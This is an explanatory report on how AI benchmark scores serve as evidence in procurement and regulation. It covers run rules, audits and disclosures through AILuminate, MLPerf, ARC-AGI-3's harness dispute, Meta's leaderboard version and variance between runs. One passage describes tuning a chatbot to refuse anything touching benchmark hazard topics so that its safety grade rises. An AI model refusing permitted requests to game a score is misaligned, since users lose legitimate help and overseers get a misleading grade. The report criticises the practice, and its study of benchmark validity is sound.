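# From AI benchmark to evidence: the rules, audits and disclosures behind scores used in procurement, product claims and regulation

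## What a benchmark must do when a buyer or regulator relies on it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that lets people compare AI systems. Researchers built most benchmarks to study models, but companies now also quote the scores in product launches, buyers use them to choose between vendors, and lawmakers have begun to write benchmarks into regulation. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues give the EU's AI Act as an example in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that covers about 110 critical studies. Under the Act, benchmarks are to inform the accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems and help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

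When a buyer or regulator relies on a score, the score becomes part of assurance, meaning the evidence and checks that justify another party's reliance on a claim about a system. The score may be calculated the same way as in a research paper, but somebody now stands to gain from a high number, at another party's expense if it is wrong.

### From test item to score

A benchmark begins with items, which may be questions, prompts or longer assignments. A harness, the software that runs the test, sends each item to the AI system and collects the answer. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the answer is correct or acceptable. The score summarizes those decisions, usually as one number.

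*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark GSM8K to show how these parts support a claim. GSM8K is intended to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its items are grade-school word problems with short answers, and the grader checks for an exact match with the answer key. A score of 90% means only that the final answers matched the key on nine problems in ten. The further claim that the model can reason through mathematics depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

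AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chat systems run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has the same parts on a larger scale. Its items are more than 24,000 prompts inviting a chatbot to produce something dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable, across twelve hazard categories. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the grader as an ensemble of specialised language models, with human raters checking a small percentage of the responses. The output is a five-step grade, from Poor to Excellent. A non-specialist buyer may look only at that grade, although a badly chosen prompt or an unreliable grader could have changed it.

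### Submitters, operators and relying parties

The submitter is the organisation that enters a system for testing, and it usually profits from a good score. The benchmark operator writes the rules, runs or supervises the test and publishes the results. The relying party is the buyer, regulator, insurer or user who acts on those results. Many published AI scores involve no operator. The developer downloads a public benchmark, runs it on its own model and reports the score in the launch announcement.

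Submitters will pay a lot for a high score. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Such spending isn't dishonest, but a customer on an ordinary subscription may not get a system that uses as much computing power. Buyers also can't tell how many runs the submitter made or which settings it tried unless the submitter publishes them.

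People who rely on a benchmark want to know how a system will behave when they use it, and they need to compare vendors on equal terms. In its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), MLCommons told the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, that AI providers cite their own evaluations, each bank builds its own internal tests, and risk managers and examiners can compare little across firms. MLCommons argues that buyers and regulators can put more trust in evidence that comes from someone other than the seller. But a manager who has already chosen a vendor may care more about having a grade on file than about whether the grade is right.

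The letter also supports the case for bodies like MLCommons, but these operators have interests of their own. MLCommons has more than 125 member organisations, and engineers from Google, Meta and Microsoft worked on AILuminate. For the first published results, according to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons chose the four vendors of greatest public interest (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), added an older open model as a control, and let companies that sponsored the effort choose to be included. Sponsors were not promised a good grade, and the MLCommons board balances academia, small companies and large ones. Still, an operator needs the cooperation of the firms it grades, which may stay away if it is too strict, while buyers have no reason to look at the results if it is too lenient. MLCommons would also help the companies it examines to prepare, under a programme announced in February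 2026 that would offer developers practice tests to guide the tuning of their models as well as official tests, with a risk label for use in procurement.

### Exploratory use and assurance use

When a researcher comparing two training methods relies on a misleading benchmark score, they lose some time, and the next experiment will probably expose the mistake. When a hospital buys a system because of such a score, the error may last as long as the contract. A misleading score can also make an advertisement false or a regulatory filing defective.

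Random errors can also become a bias when the person reporting a score has a stake in it. For a researcher with no stake, variation between runs raises the score about as often as it lowers it. But if ten vendors each run a test several times and publish their best score, all ten scores will be too high, and the vendor whose results vary most between runs may rank first.

Some benchmark operators formally separate research use from use in marketing or decision-making. SPEC, which has published computer-speed benchmarks since the late 1980s, has a research group whose benchmarks are mainly for analysing prototypes and early results. It separates these from the conventional benchmarks that vendors use for "direct comparison and marketing of existing products". AILuminate's rules make a similar distinction between current and retired versions. After MLCommons retires a version, developers may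 still use it internally, and scientists may publish new results from it if they also report the newest version. Anyone publishing a score from the old version must declare it obsolete and unfit for safety assessment or decision-making.

### What a challenger would ask

A losing bidder, a competitor or an agency's technical staff may challenge a score used as evidence. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, sets a suitable standard for such disputes by requiring measurements used for assurance to be reliable, reproducible and falsifiable.

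A challenger would probably start by asking what the operator tested. The answer should identify the system under test, which is the complete, fixed configuration of model version, settings, prompts and filters. Ghosh and colleagues' register of benchmark failures includes a test run under settings that differ from those customers normally get. A vendor could also add a new system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) after the test and keep quoting the old grade, but under AILuminate's rules the altered system counts as untested. The challenger would then ask whether another run, preferably by someone else, gives the same result within a stated margin, since a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways.

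The challenger would also ask whether the developer tuned the system to the benchmark. A company that studied AILuminate's hazard topics could train its chatbot to refuse any question that touches them, which would raise the grade without a matching gain in safety. The AILuminate rules discourage such techniques and allow MLCommons to exclude systems that use them. Another concern is whether the test items were secret and correct. A model that was trained on the questions may be recalling the answers, and a mistake in the answer key lowers the scores of systems that answered correctly. The challenger would also ask who checked the result and whether the checker depended on the submitter for money or access.

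Omissions are harder to find, because every published figure can be accurate. AILuminate's first version graded single responses to single prompts in English, so it did not cover hazards that build up over a long conversation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under standard use, but that safety fell in every model tested when the prompts were designed to defeat the safeguards. A firm planning to release a chatbot to the public would need both findings.

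### How the computer industry came to write run rules

In the 1980s, banks and shops were starting to process transactions online, and computer makers competed to show that their machines could handle the most per second. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) is an account from inside the body that eventually took charge of the tests. It describes how, from the middle of the decade, vendors advertised results on TP1, a test that had come out of IBM. TP1 left out the network and the pauses of human users, which inflated the figures, and nobody supervised how vendors ran it.

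In April 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 collaborators published a better test, DebitCredit. It included the network and the users, required 95% of transactions to finish in under a second, and obliged vendors to state the cost of the whole system, including five years' maintenance. According to Shanley, the abuse still got worse. Vendors often dropped the requirements that slowed their systems down but still quoted the name of the test, and no one could reject their results.

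The industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) on 10 August 1988. In the same year, a few workstation vendors founded SPEC, saying they preferred honest data to marketing hype. Both bodies issued run rules, the written conditions a benchmark run must meet for its result to count. SPEC gave every vendor the same source code, drawn from existing applications, to compile and tune for its own machine. The TPC's first benchmark, in November 1989, required a public report with all the test data.

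The TPC added most of its other rules and procedures after something had gone wrong. Rival vendors read the reports and complained, but the council had no way to rule on complaints, so during 1990 and 1991 it assigned an advisory board to investigate them. Advertising then went beyond the approved results, and the council adopted fair-use rules in June 1991. In April 1993 a consulting firm, the Standish Group, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software solely to inflate its TPC scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the written specification, and Shanley grants that it had some justification. The TPC never ruled on the option, but it banned features made for the benchmark that had no real-world use, and it created certified auditors to approve each result before publication. Oracle withdrew its results by October 1994.

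Shanley worked for the TPC, so his judgement that the auditors stopped most bad results is the organisation's view of itself. But he acknowledges that real-world performance grew far less than the top score on that first benchmark, which rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, a factor of about 111. Part of the rise came from vendors learning how best to run the test.

MLPerf took this approach to AI hardware. A group of researchers and engineers launched it on 2 May 2018. MLPerf's *Press Releases* (2019) name SPEC as a model, and *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) also credits the TPC. The first results followed on 12 December 2018, with the stated purpose of helping decision makers assess existing products. Submitters in the "closed" division used the same model so that their results could be compared directly, while the "open" division allowed other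 designs. MLCommons grew out of the MLPerf community in 2020.

MLCommons moved into safety benchmarking with a trial version of AILuminate in 2024. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the trial version's developers found a series of problems that would have given users a false sense of safety, and began to keep a list of issues and fixes. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the full version, AILuminate 1.0, which MLCommons released in December 2024. It adopted MLPerf's idea of enforceable run rules, but not its practice of publishing submitters' code so that others can study and replicate their results. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts hidden and, at launch, withheld the grader from developers whose systems it tested, so an outsider who doubts a grade cannot simply run the official test again.

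### Speed tests and tests of behaviour

Only some of the rules carried over because MLPerf and AILuminate measure different things. MLPerf measures speed at a fixed quality, since otherwise a vendor could go faster by letting the model make more mistakes. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019) remark in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* that giving up 1% of accuracy to halve the cost is sensible for identifying cat photos but risky for detecting pedestrians. Their rules therefore set a minimum accuracy. On the heavier image-classification task, the original model labels 76.456% of images correctly, and a submission must keep 99% of that accuracy, or about 75.7%. MLPerf's training test measures how long a model takes to reach a set quality. Mattson and colleagues show that counting images processed per second would mislead, because larger batches let more chips work at once but can also add 30% to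 the computation needed to reach the same accuracy.

A test of behaviour has no such quality floor, because quality is what it measures. When AILuminate grades a chatbot, the grade depends on the grader's decisions, so the grader's mistakes make the grade less accurate. People can also dispute the definition of quality, whereas they agree on what a second is. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a target with a contested definition. Run rules can establish that two chatbots faced the same prompts under the same conditions, but not that the prompts and the grader captured what a buyer means by safe.

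### How research benchmarks measure up

Many of the benchmarks that model developers quote came from research papers and never had a body like the TPC to oversee them. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices drawn from the literature and from interviews with policymakers, developers and users. At least two of the researchers scored each benchmark, giving up to 15 points per practice. For 14 of the 24, the benchmark's developers neither ran a model more than once nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty, so a reader could not tell a real difference between models from noise. Seventeen had no easy script for replicating their published results, and four more had scripts that replicated only some of the results. MMLU, a widely quoted set of multiple-choice exam questions, had the lowest average score, 5.5, while GPQA,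 a set of difficult science questions, averaged 11.0. Model developers had been reporting the two side by side without mentioning any difference in quality.

*BetterBench* gave every practice equal weight, so listing a contact person counted as much as running a significance test. It also left specialists in each field to judge construct validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. In November 2025, Bean and colleagues examined construct validity in a much larger sample of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. One of their examples is a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the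 arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The later survey covers papers published from 2018 to 2024, largely the same period as *BetterBench*, and its sample was far less selective, so the percentages don't show that practice deteriorated after *BetterBench*. Both surveys found that published benchmarks often lack the statistics a buyer would need.

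Better statistics would answer only some of a challenger's questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still systematically miss part of the quality it is meant to measure. It cautions policymakers against treating benchmark results alone as assurance. Official guidance is at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on draft voluntary practices. It wrote that consistent ways of making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". A companion NIST publication from February 2026, on estimating the uncertainty of benchmark scores, lists procurers among its intended readers.

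## Defining the system and the conditions tested

A score applies only to the system that produced it, so the run rules must define that system's boundaries. For AILuminate, MLCommons defines the system as everything that operates between receiving a prompt and delivering a response. This may include one language model, several or none, along with filters, a component that looks up documents, and any other intermediate step. Changing any element that affects this workflow creates a different system, even if the product name stays the same.

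This definition suits buyers of a finished chatbot, who receive all its components. It also means that the same model can have two different grades that are both correct. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes AILuminate as suitable both for bare models, without external safeguards, and for systems with moderation filters around them. If a company licenses a bare model because of a grade earned with filters, that grade is not evidence of how the model performs without them.

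MLCommons tests systems as black boxes, sending prompts and collecting responses without asking vendors for their code. This shows how a system answered during the test, but MLCommons depends on the vendor to report what the system consisted of and whether anything has changed since.

### Settings that change the score

A fuller list of what to record comes from a group of governments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Best Practice* (2026), gives advice to outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, and it was known until recently as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the July 2026 document it advises evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code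 and every relevant setting. The settings most likely to matter to a buyer are these:

| What to fix | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | Developers release updated models under the same or nearly the same name. |
| System prompt | Standing instructions can make a model more cautious, more talkative or better at a task. |
| Temperature | This setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Some variation remains even at zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. |
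| Reasoning effort | More reasoning before the answer generally improves performance and costs more. |
| Tools | Web search may let a model find the answers online, and a code interpreter lets it calculate. |
| Filters and safeguards | They can block harmful answers, but also cause refusals that lower a capability score. |
| Provider and serving settings | A host may limit how much text the model can take in, or compress the model to save memory. |

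Several companies may host the same openly available model, and the International Network warns that their versions can differ materially in capability. A result from one host is therefore weak evidence for a customer who plans to use another.

### MLPerf's divisions and availability categories

A speed result depends on hardware as well as software, so MLPerf's submission rules from around version 4.0 require each entry to include a file describing both. The file describes the processors, memory, storage, network, cooling and accelerators (the chips that do most of the AI computation), and identifies the main software by version. It also has a field for hardware notes, where the sample entry reports overclocking, which means running hardware above its rated speed.

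The submitter also chooses between the closed and open divisions. A closed entry must match the model and procedure of MLPerf's reference version. For a training test, the submitted code must let reviewers check how the submitter prepared the data, the order in which the model received it, the model's starting values and the training settings. Submitters in the open division disclose the same training details, but these need not match the reference. For datacentre tests of finished models, submitters can also enter a network division, in which requests reach the system through network equipment.

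MLPerf publishes separate results tables for its closed and open divisions. A closed result supports the claim that one machine runs a given task faster than another. An open result may be faster because of a different model or method, so a buyer can't attribute the difference to the machine. If a closed entry breaks the rules and the submitter doesn't correct it adequately, the review committee can ask for it to be moved to the open division or withdrawn.

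Even a perfectly documented result is of little use to a buyer who can't get the machine. MLPerf therefore also sorts entries by availability. To count as available, a system or component must pass four tests:

1. It has a price, either advertised or given on request.
2. At least one third party has already rented it or, for equipment installed on the customer's premises, received a shipment.
3. There is public evidence that it is available, such as a product page or a company statement.
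4. Other third parties can reasonably rent or buy it by the submission date.

For the fourth test, MLPerf takes the size of the order into account. Customers should be able to get small systems on demand, whereas the largest may take a few months and be in limited supply. A vendor may apply ordinary conditions of sale, such as a credit check or export restrictions, but may not limit sales to customers approved for "early access". The software must also be available, though a beta version qualifies if customers can get it and the vendor will include its optimisations in a later official release.

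The preview category is for systems that are not yet on sale. The submitter promises to enter the system as available in the next round or, if that comes too soon, in the first round after 140 days. The available system must perform at least as well as the preview, allowing for noise. If it doesn't appear in that round, or is slower, MLPerf marks the preview result as invalid.

The available system may differ in size from the preview, so the training rules set out how to compare them. A larger system must finish training sooner than the preview did. For a smaller one, the comparison uses training time multiplied by the number of chips. If a 512-chip preview took 10 minutes, or 5,120 chip-minutes, a 256-chip available system would have to finish in less than 20 minutes. When a submitter has also published power measurements, MLPerf compares performance relative to power, so the vendor can't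 meet the requirement simply by using more electricity.

Until the submitter's deadline passes, a preview result depends on a promise to make the system available, and a customer may sign a contract before MLPerf can invalidate the result. The third category, "research, development, or internal", requires no such promise, but its components can't be resubmitted as available until the round after next or until 221 days have passed, whichever is later. This presumably discourages vendors from calling a nearly finished product "research" to avoid the commitment a preview requires.

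### Identical conditions or each model's best performance

In MLPerf's closed division, every submitter uses the same model. A benchmark that compares models can standardize only the prompts and settings, and that may not be fair. Suppose the harness accepts only answers in a format that one developer's model produces reliably and another's does not. The second model may solve just as many problems but get a much lower score.

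The alternative is elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance. The result then depends partly on the evaluator's skill and effort. If a vendor spends months on the prompt for its own model and an afternoon on its competitor's, it learns little about which model is better.

The International Network resolves part of the problem by separating how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator scores them. It recommends always scoring all models with the same criteria and graders. Whether the prompts and settings should also be identical depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To find out what a model is capable of, an evaluator should look for conditions that suit that model. The network warns that an unsuitable prompt "tells you little about what that model could do".

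A regulator worried about misuse has good reason to prefer the best performance evaluators can bring out, because determined users will also try many prompts. A company choosing a customer-service chatbot is usually better served by a test under the conditions it will use. If its budget allows only low reasoning effort, a score at maximum effort doesn't show how the chatbot will perform for it. The network therefore advises making the prompts, style of interaction and difficulty resemble real use as far as is practical.

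Elicitation can also inflate a score. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, some of the gain will come from the chosen prompt happening to suit those questions. The International Network calls tuning on the reported data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three non-overlapping sets: two to five items for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. For a 200-item benchmark, that might mean 4 items for first experiments, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. The evaluator should not look at those 50 until tuning is finished. The evaluator should also record which settings were tried, which were discarded and why.

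The split makes scores less precise because they are based on fewer questions, such as 50 instead of 200. The network says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets matters more. Its guidance is voluntary and mainly covers automated tests of capability. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, and it refers evaluators to other documents for the additional problems raised by AI agents, which take many steps and use tools.

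### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In 2026, a public dispute arose over the choice of conditions in a test for agents. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the goal and how the game works by trying things. Humans can solve all the games, and an AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

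The foundation, usually known as ARC Prize, tested every model through a deliberately plain harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received a low official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the model's memory. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest messages.

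OpenAI ran the games again, this time keeping the model's private reasoning and using "compaction", which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable. It uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex, so the changed harness is closer to what its customers get. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that official scores exclude settings specific to one provider so that comparisons are fair. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, later took a position that partly accommodated OpenAI's argument. According to the technology site Noqta, he would permit general-purpose settings open to all of a provider's customers, but not a harness built to solve the benchmark. ARC Prize had seen a harness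 engineered for particular public games take an Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, to 97.1% on one game and leave it at 0% on another.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results for both conditions in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses the developer's own way of managing memory. Reasoning effort affected scores far more on the standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, than on the adapted one, where they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%.

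The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence on the strength of the 99.9%. The headline goes too far, since a weak model would not have reached that score with the same harness. But the gap between the 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% reflects a difference in harnesses as well as models. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

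In November 2026 the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Only the 70.3% score can be compared with other models' scores on the standard harness. It measures how well Astra plays when it must decide what to write down and carry forward, but it probably understates the performance a customer would get with OpenAI's recommended settings. The 100% score is better evidence of that performance, at least for games of this kind.

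A buyer comparing two companies' models needs to know which harness produced each score. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The first score comes from the adapted harness, so the comparison is fair only if Fable used it too. A buyer who instead compared Astra's 70.3% with Fable's 97.72% would put Fable far ahead, perhaps only because the harnesses differed.

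Neither score is much evidence of performance on work outside such games. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. Its testing policy says it uses a single run and does not average scores, so differences of a point or two deserve little weight. ARC Prize also promises in the policy to label the harness for each result and to declare any tools, which are off by default. The policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra results in the September table cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791, so a challenger could fairly ask which version of the rule applied.

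### Llama 4 Maverick and the version on the leaderboard

With Astra, everyone at least agreed on which model ARC Prize had tested. But when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score from a different model than the one developers could download. The score was 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. It put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

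According to *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying*, a blog post that draws on reporting by TechCrunch, Meta said in its own materials that the score came from an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality". The post also says researchers noticed that this version used more emojis and gave longer, more polished answers than the public one. Voters may well like such answers, so the ranking was poor evidence about the model that Meta had released.

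Meta denied a more serious accusation, that it had trained its models on test sets, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice president of generative AI, called "simply not true". He attributed the public model's mixed results to hosting companies that were still stabilising their versions of it. This may have been correct, but it did not explain why Meta had advertised the public model with the experimental model's score.

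Two days after the problem became known, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from model providers. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also announced that it was updating its leaderboard policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

The blog post treats the episode as close to fraud, which is harsh because Meta did disclose the difference, though where few readers would see it. A clear rule would have prevented the argument. Under AILuminate's definition, the experimental chatbot and the public one are two systems, and each needs its own result. A version that no customer could obtain would not have qualified as "available" under MLPerf's availability tests.

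In the same month, another released model differed from the version tested, though without any suggestion of a trick. In December 2024, ARC Prize had tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, it confirmed that the released model was not the one tested. ARC Prize added a notice to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* and promised new results. The notice was helpful, but the preview's score had already circulated for almost four months. No rule like MLPerf's preview rule required OpenAI to match that score with the model it sold.

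### When a result lapses

An accurate test result can stop applying if the system later changes. This happens easily with hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, because the provider can change them without the customer doing anything. The International Network lists possible causes, including model compression, software bugs and changes to the provider's configuration, and notes that they are hard to detect from an overall score.

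Some developers put a date in the model's name, which helps buyers tell versions apart. In September 2026 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's table. A version labelled 1017, from 17 October, scored 78.1%. A buyer who knew only the name "V4.1 Flash" could not tell which score applied. Both versions scored 94.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1, so a buyer who looked only at that benchmark might conclude that nothing had changed.

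To catch a badly configured model, the International Network suggests trying the small exploratory set first and investigating any results that are far from the published ones. This check is quick and should reveal a seriously broken model, but a set of two to five items will almost certainly miss a drop of a few percentage points.

A result can also lapse because the benchmark has changed. MLCommons does not state how long an AILuminate score remains valid. It says only that every official score belongs to a specific release of the benchmark. The release matters because MLCommons may add or replace prompts, and because most grades are relative to a reference based on the safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is graded "Good" if it produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, and "Fair" if it produces more than 1.5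 times as many. Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, of less than 0.1% violating responses.

Suppose a chatbot gives violating responses to 1% of prompts, and the reference does too. The chatbot's grade is "Good". If small open models improve and a later release uses a reference with a rate of 0.6%, the same chatbot's rate is 1.67 times the reference's and its grade drops to "Fair", even though it is no less safe than before. A buyer comparing the old grade with the new one could easily mistake the drop for a decline in safety.

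MLPerf uses a compatibility table to show where results from different versions of a benchmark remain comparable between rounds. A preview must include at least one benchmark that will still be compatible when the available system is due, so that others can check whether the vendor kept its promise. If an unexpected change leaves no compatible benchmark, the submitter can run the old one during the review period. MLPerf uses that result to validate the preview but doesn't publish it.

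At other times a benchmark stays the same and models become too good for it. By late November 2026, eight months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, five entries in ARC Prize's table had scores above 97% on it. Those scores are still correct, but they no longer help much in choosing between the five. ARC Prize plans to release a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, partly for this reason and partly because its hidden games become more exposed each time it sends them to a provider.

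Retesting is therefore due when the vendor changes any of the settings in the table above, when the customer moves to a different host, or when the operator issues a release whose results are not comparable with the old ones. In practice, operators mostly respond to new products. MLCommons said when it announced its AILuminate benchmarking policy in 2025 that it wanted to keep results up to date with the latest versions of models while giving developers notice and a practice test, but this does not help when a vendor changes a filter without announcing it.

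Taken literally, AILuminate's definition would require a new official test after any edit to the system prompt that affected the workflow. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts for each language, and vendors must run all of them, so few are likely to repeat it for every small edit. MLCommons also offers an online practice test, which uses the same grader and about half as many prompts, and describes its results as very close to the official ones. A vendor can use it to check whether an edit made a difference but may not publish the result under the MLCommons name, so customers have to take the vendor's word for it until the next official test.

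## Repeating a result and stating its uncertainty

People who call a score reproducible may mean any of three things. The submitter may have rerun the test on the same system and got about the same score. An outsider may have got that score using only the materials the submitter published. Or the system may have done about as well on new questions of the same kind.

A score can pass one of these checks and fail another. A vendor may get 91% every time in its own laboratory while outsiders can't, because its instructions omit a setting they need. A model that has memorised the test will score 91% for anyone who runs it but do worse on new questions. A competitor who disputes a result will mostly want to rerun it, whereas a buyer cares more about new questions, because its staff will use the model for tasks that aren't in the benchmark. Nobody can interpret a rerun or a new test without knowing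 how much the score varies when the same test is repeated under the same conditions.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. If the temperature setting is above zero, the choice is partly random, so two runs on the same question can diverge at any token. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so many evaluators expect every run to give the same output.

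The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because computers round. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used for running language models, the next number that can be represented after 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, the sum rounds back to 1.0, and it does so again when 0.0027 is added.

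The order of such additions depends on the type and number of chips, and on how many requests the server processes together. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that the varying number of requests is the main reason hosted models behave unpredictably. A vendor's score can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was during the test.

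Rounding changes a model's choice of token only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of the runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that token on. Reasoning models often have such near-ties, and they write thousands of tokens before answering.

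To measure the effect, the researchers ran four small models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. The difference is partly due to AIME'24 having fewer problems, so that one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. When the researchers switched to 32-bit numbers, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared.

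Evaluators can also make results deterministic with special software that always adds numbers in the same order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for an earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab. That is tolerable for a test, but most customers will presumably get the faster, variable service, and a deterministic test would hide the variation they will encounter. This variation can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

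Small differences between runs can grow over the many steps an AI agent takes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems for an agent to fix, and ran each configuration ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a vendor that announces a three-point improvement from one run may only have been lucky.

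Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread, and it cut the success rate of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses that setting for repeatability may measure a worse system than the one being sold.

### Differences that reruns do not reveal

Running the same test many times averages out luck, but it does not remove bias that is the same in every run, such as the effect of the prompt's wording. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wrote five rewordings of each task and simulated technical faults, such as timeouts and malformed data. Most of the agents handled the faults well. Rewording caused more trouble, and some models lost much more accuracy than others. Two tests that differ only in wording can therefore rank the same two vendors differently.

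The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it, can matter far more. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 in two scaffolds, and it solved 63.5% of the tasks in one and 34.9% in the other. The standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points in the first and 1.5 in the second, so ten runs in either would have produced a precise figure without showing how much the scaffold affected it. More runs can't settle which figure is right for a buyer, because that depends on which scaffold the buyer will use.

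When a language model does the grading, it adds errors of its own, and the operator may later replace it with a better version. Every score can then change even though the tested systems have not. To compare old and new results, the operator must either keep the old grader or regrade the stored answers with the new one.

These measurements give an idea of how large the effects can be:

| What changed | Test | Size of the effect | Source |
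|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ten identical runs) | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 2.2–6.0 points between best and worst run | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Chips and batch size | AIME'24, 30 problems | Standard deviation of 1.7–9.2 points, depending on the model | Yuan and colleagues |
| Chips and batch size | MATH500, 500 problems | Standard deviation of 0.8–1.6 points | Yuan and colleagues |
| Temperature, from 1.0 to 0 | SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview | 11.0 points lower | Bjarnason and colleagues |
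| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 | 28.6 points | Bjarnason and colleagues |

The models in these experiments are open ones of modest size, so the figures may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

### How MLPerf makes results replicable

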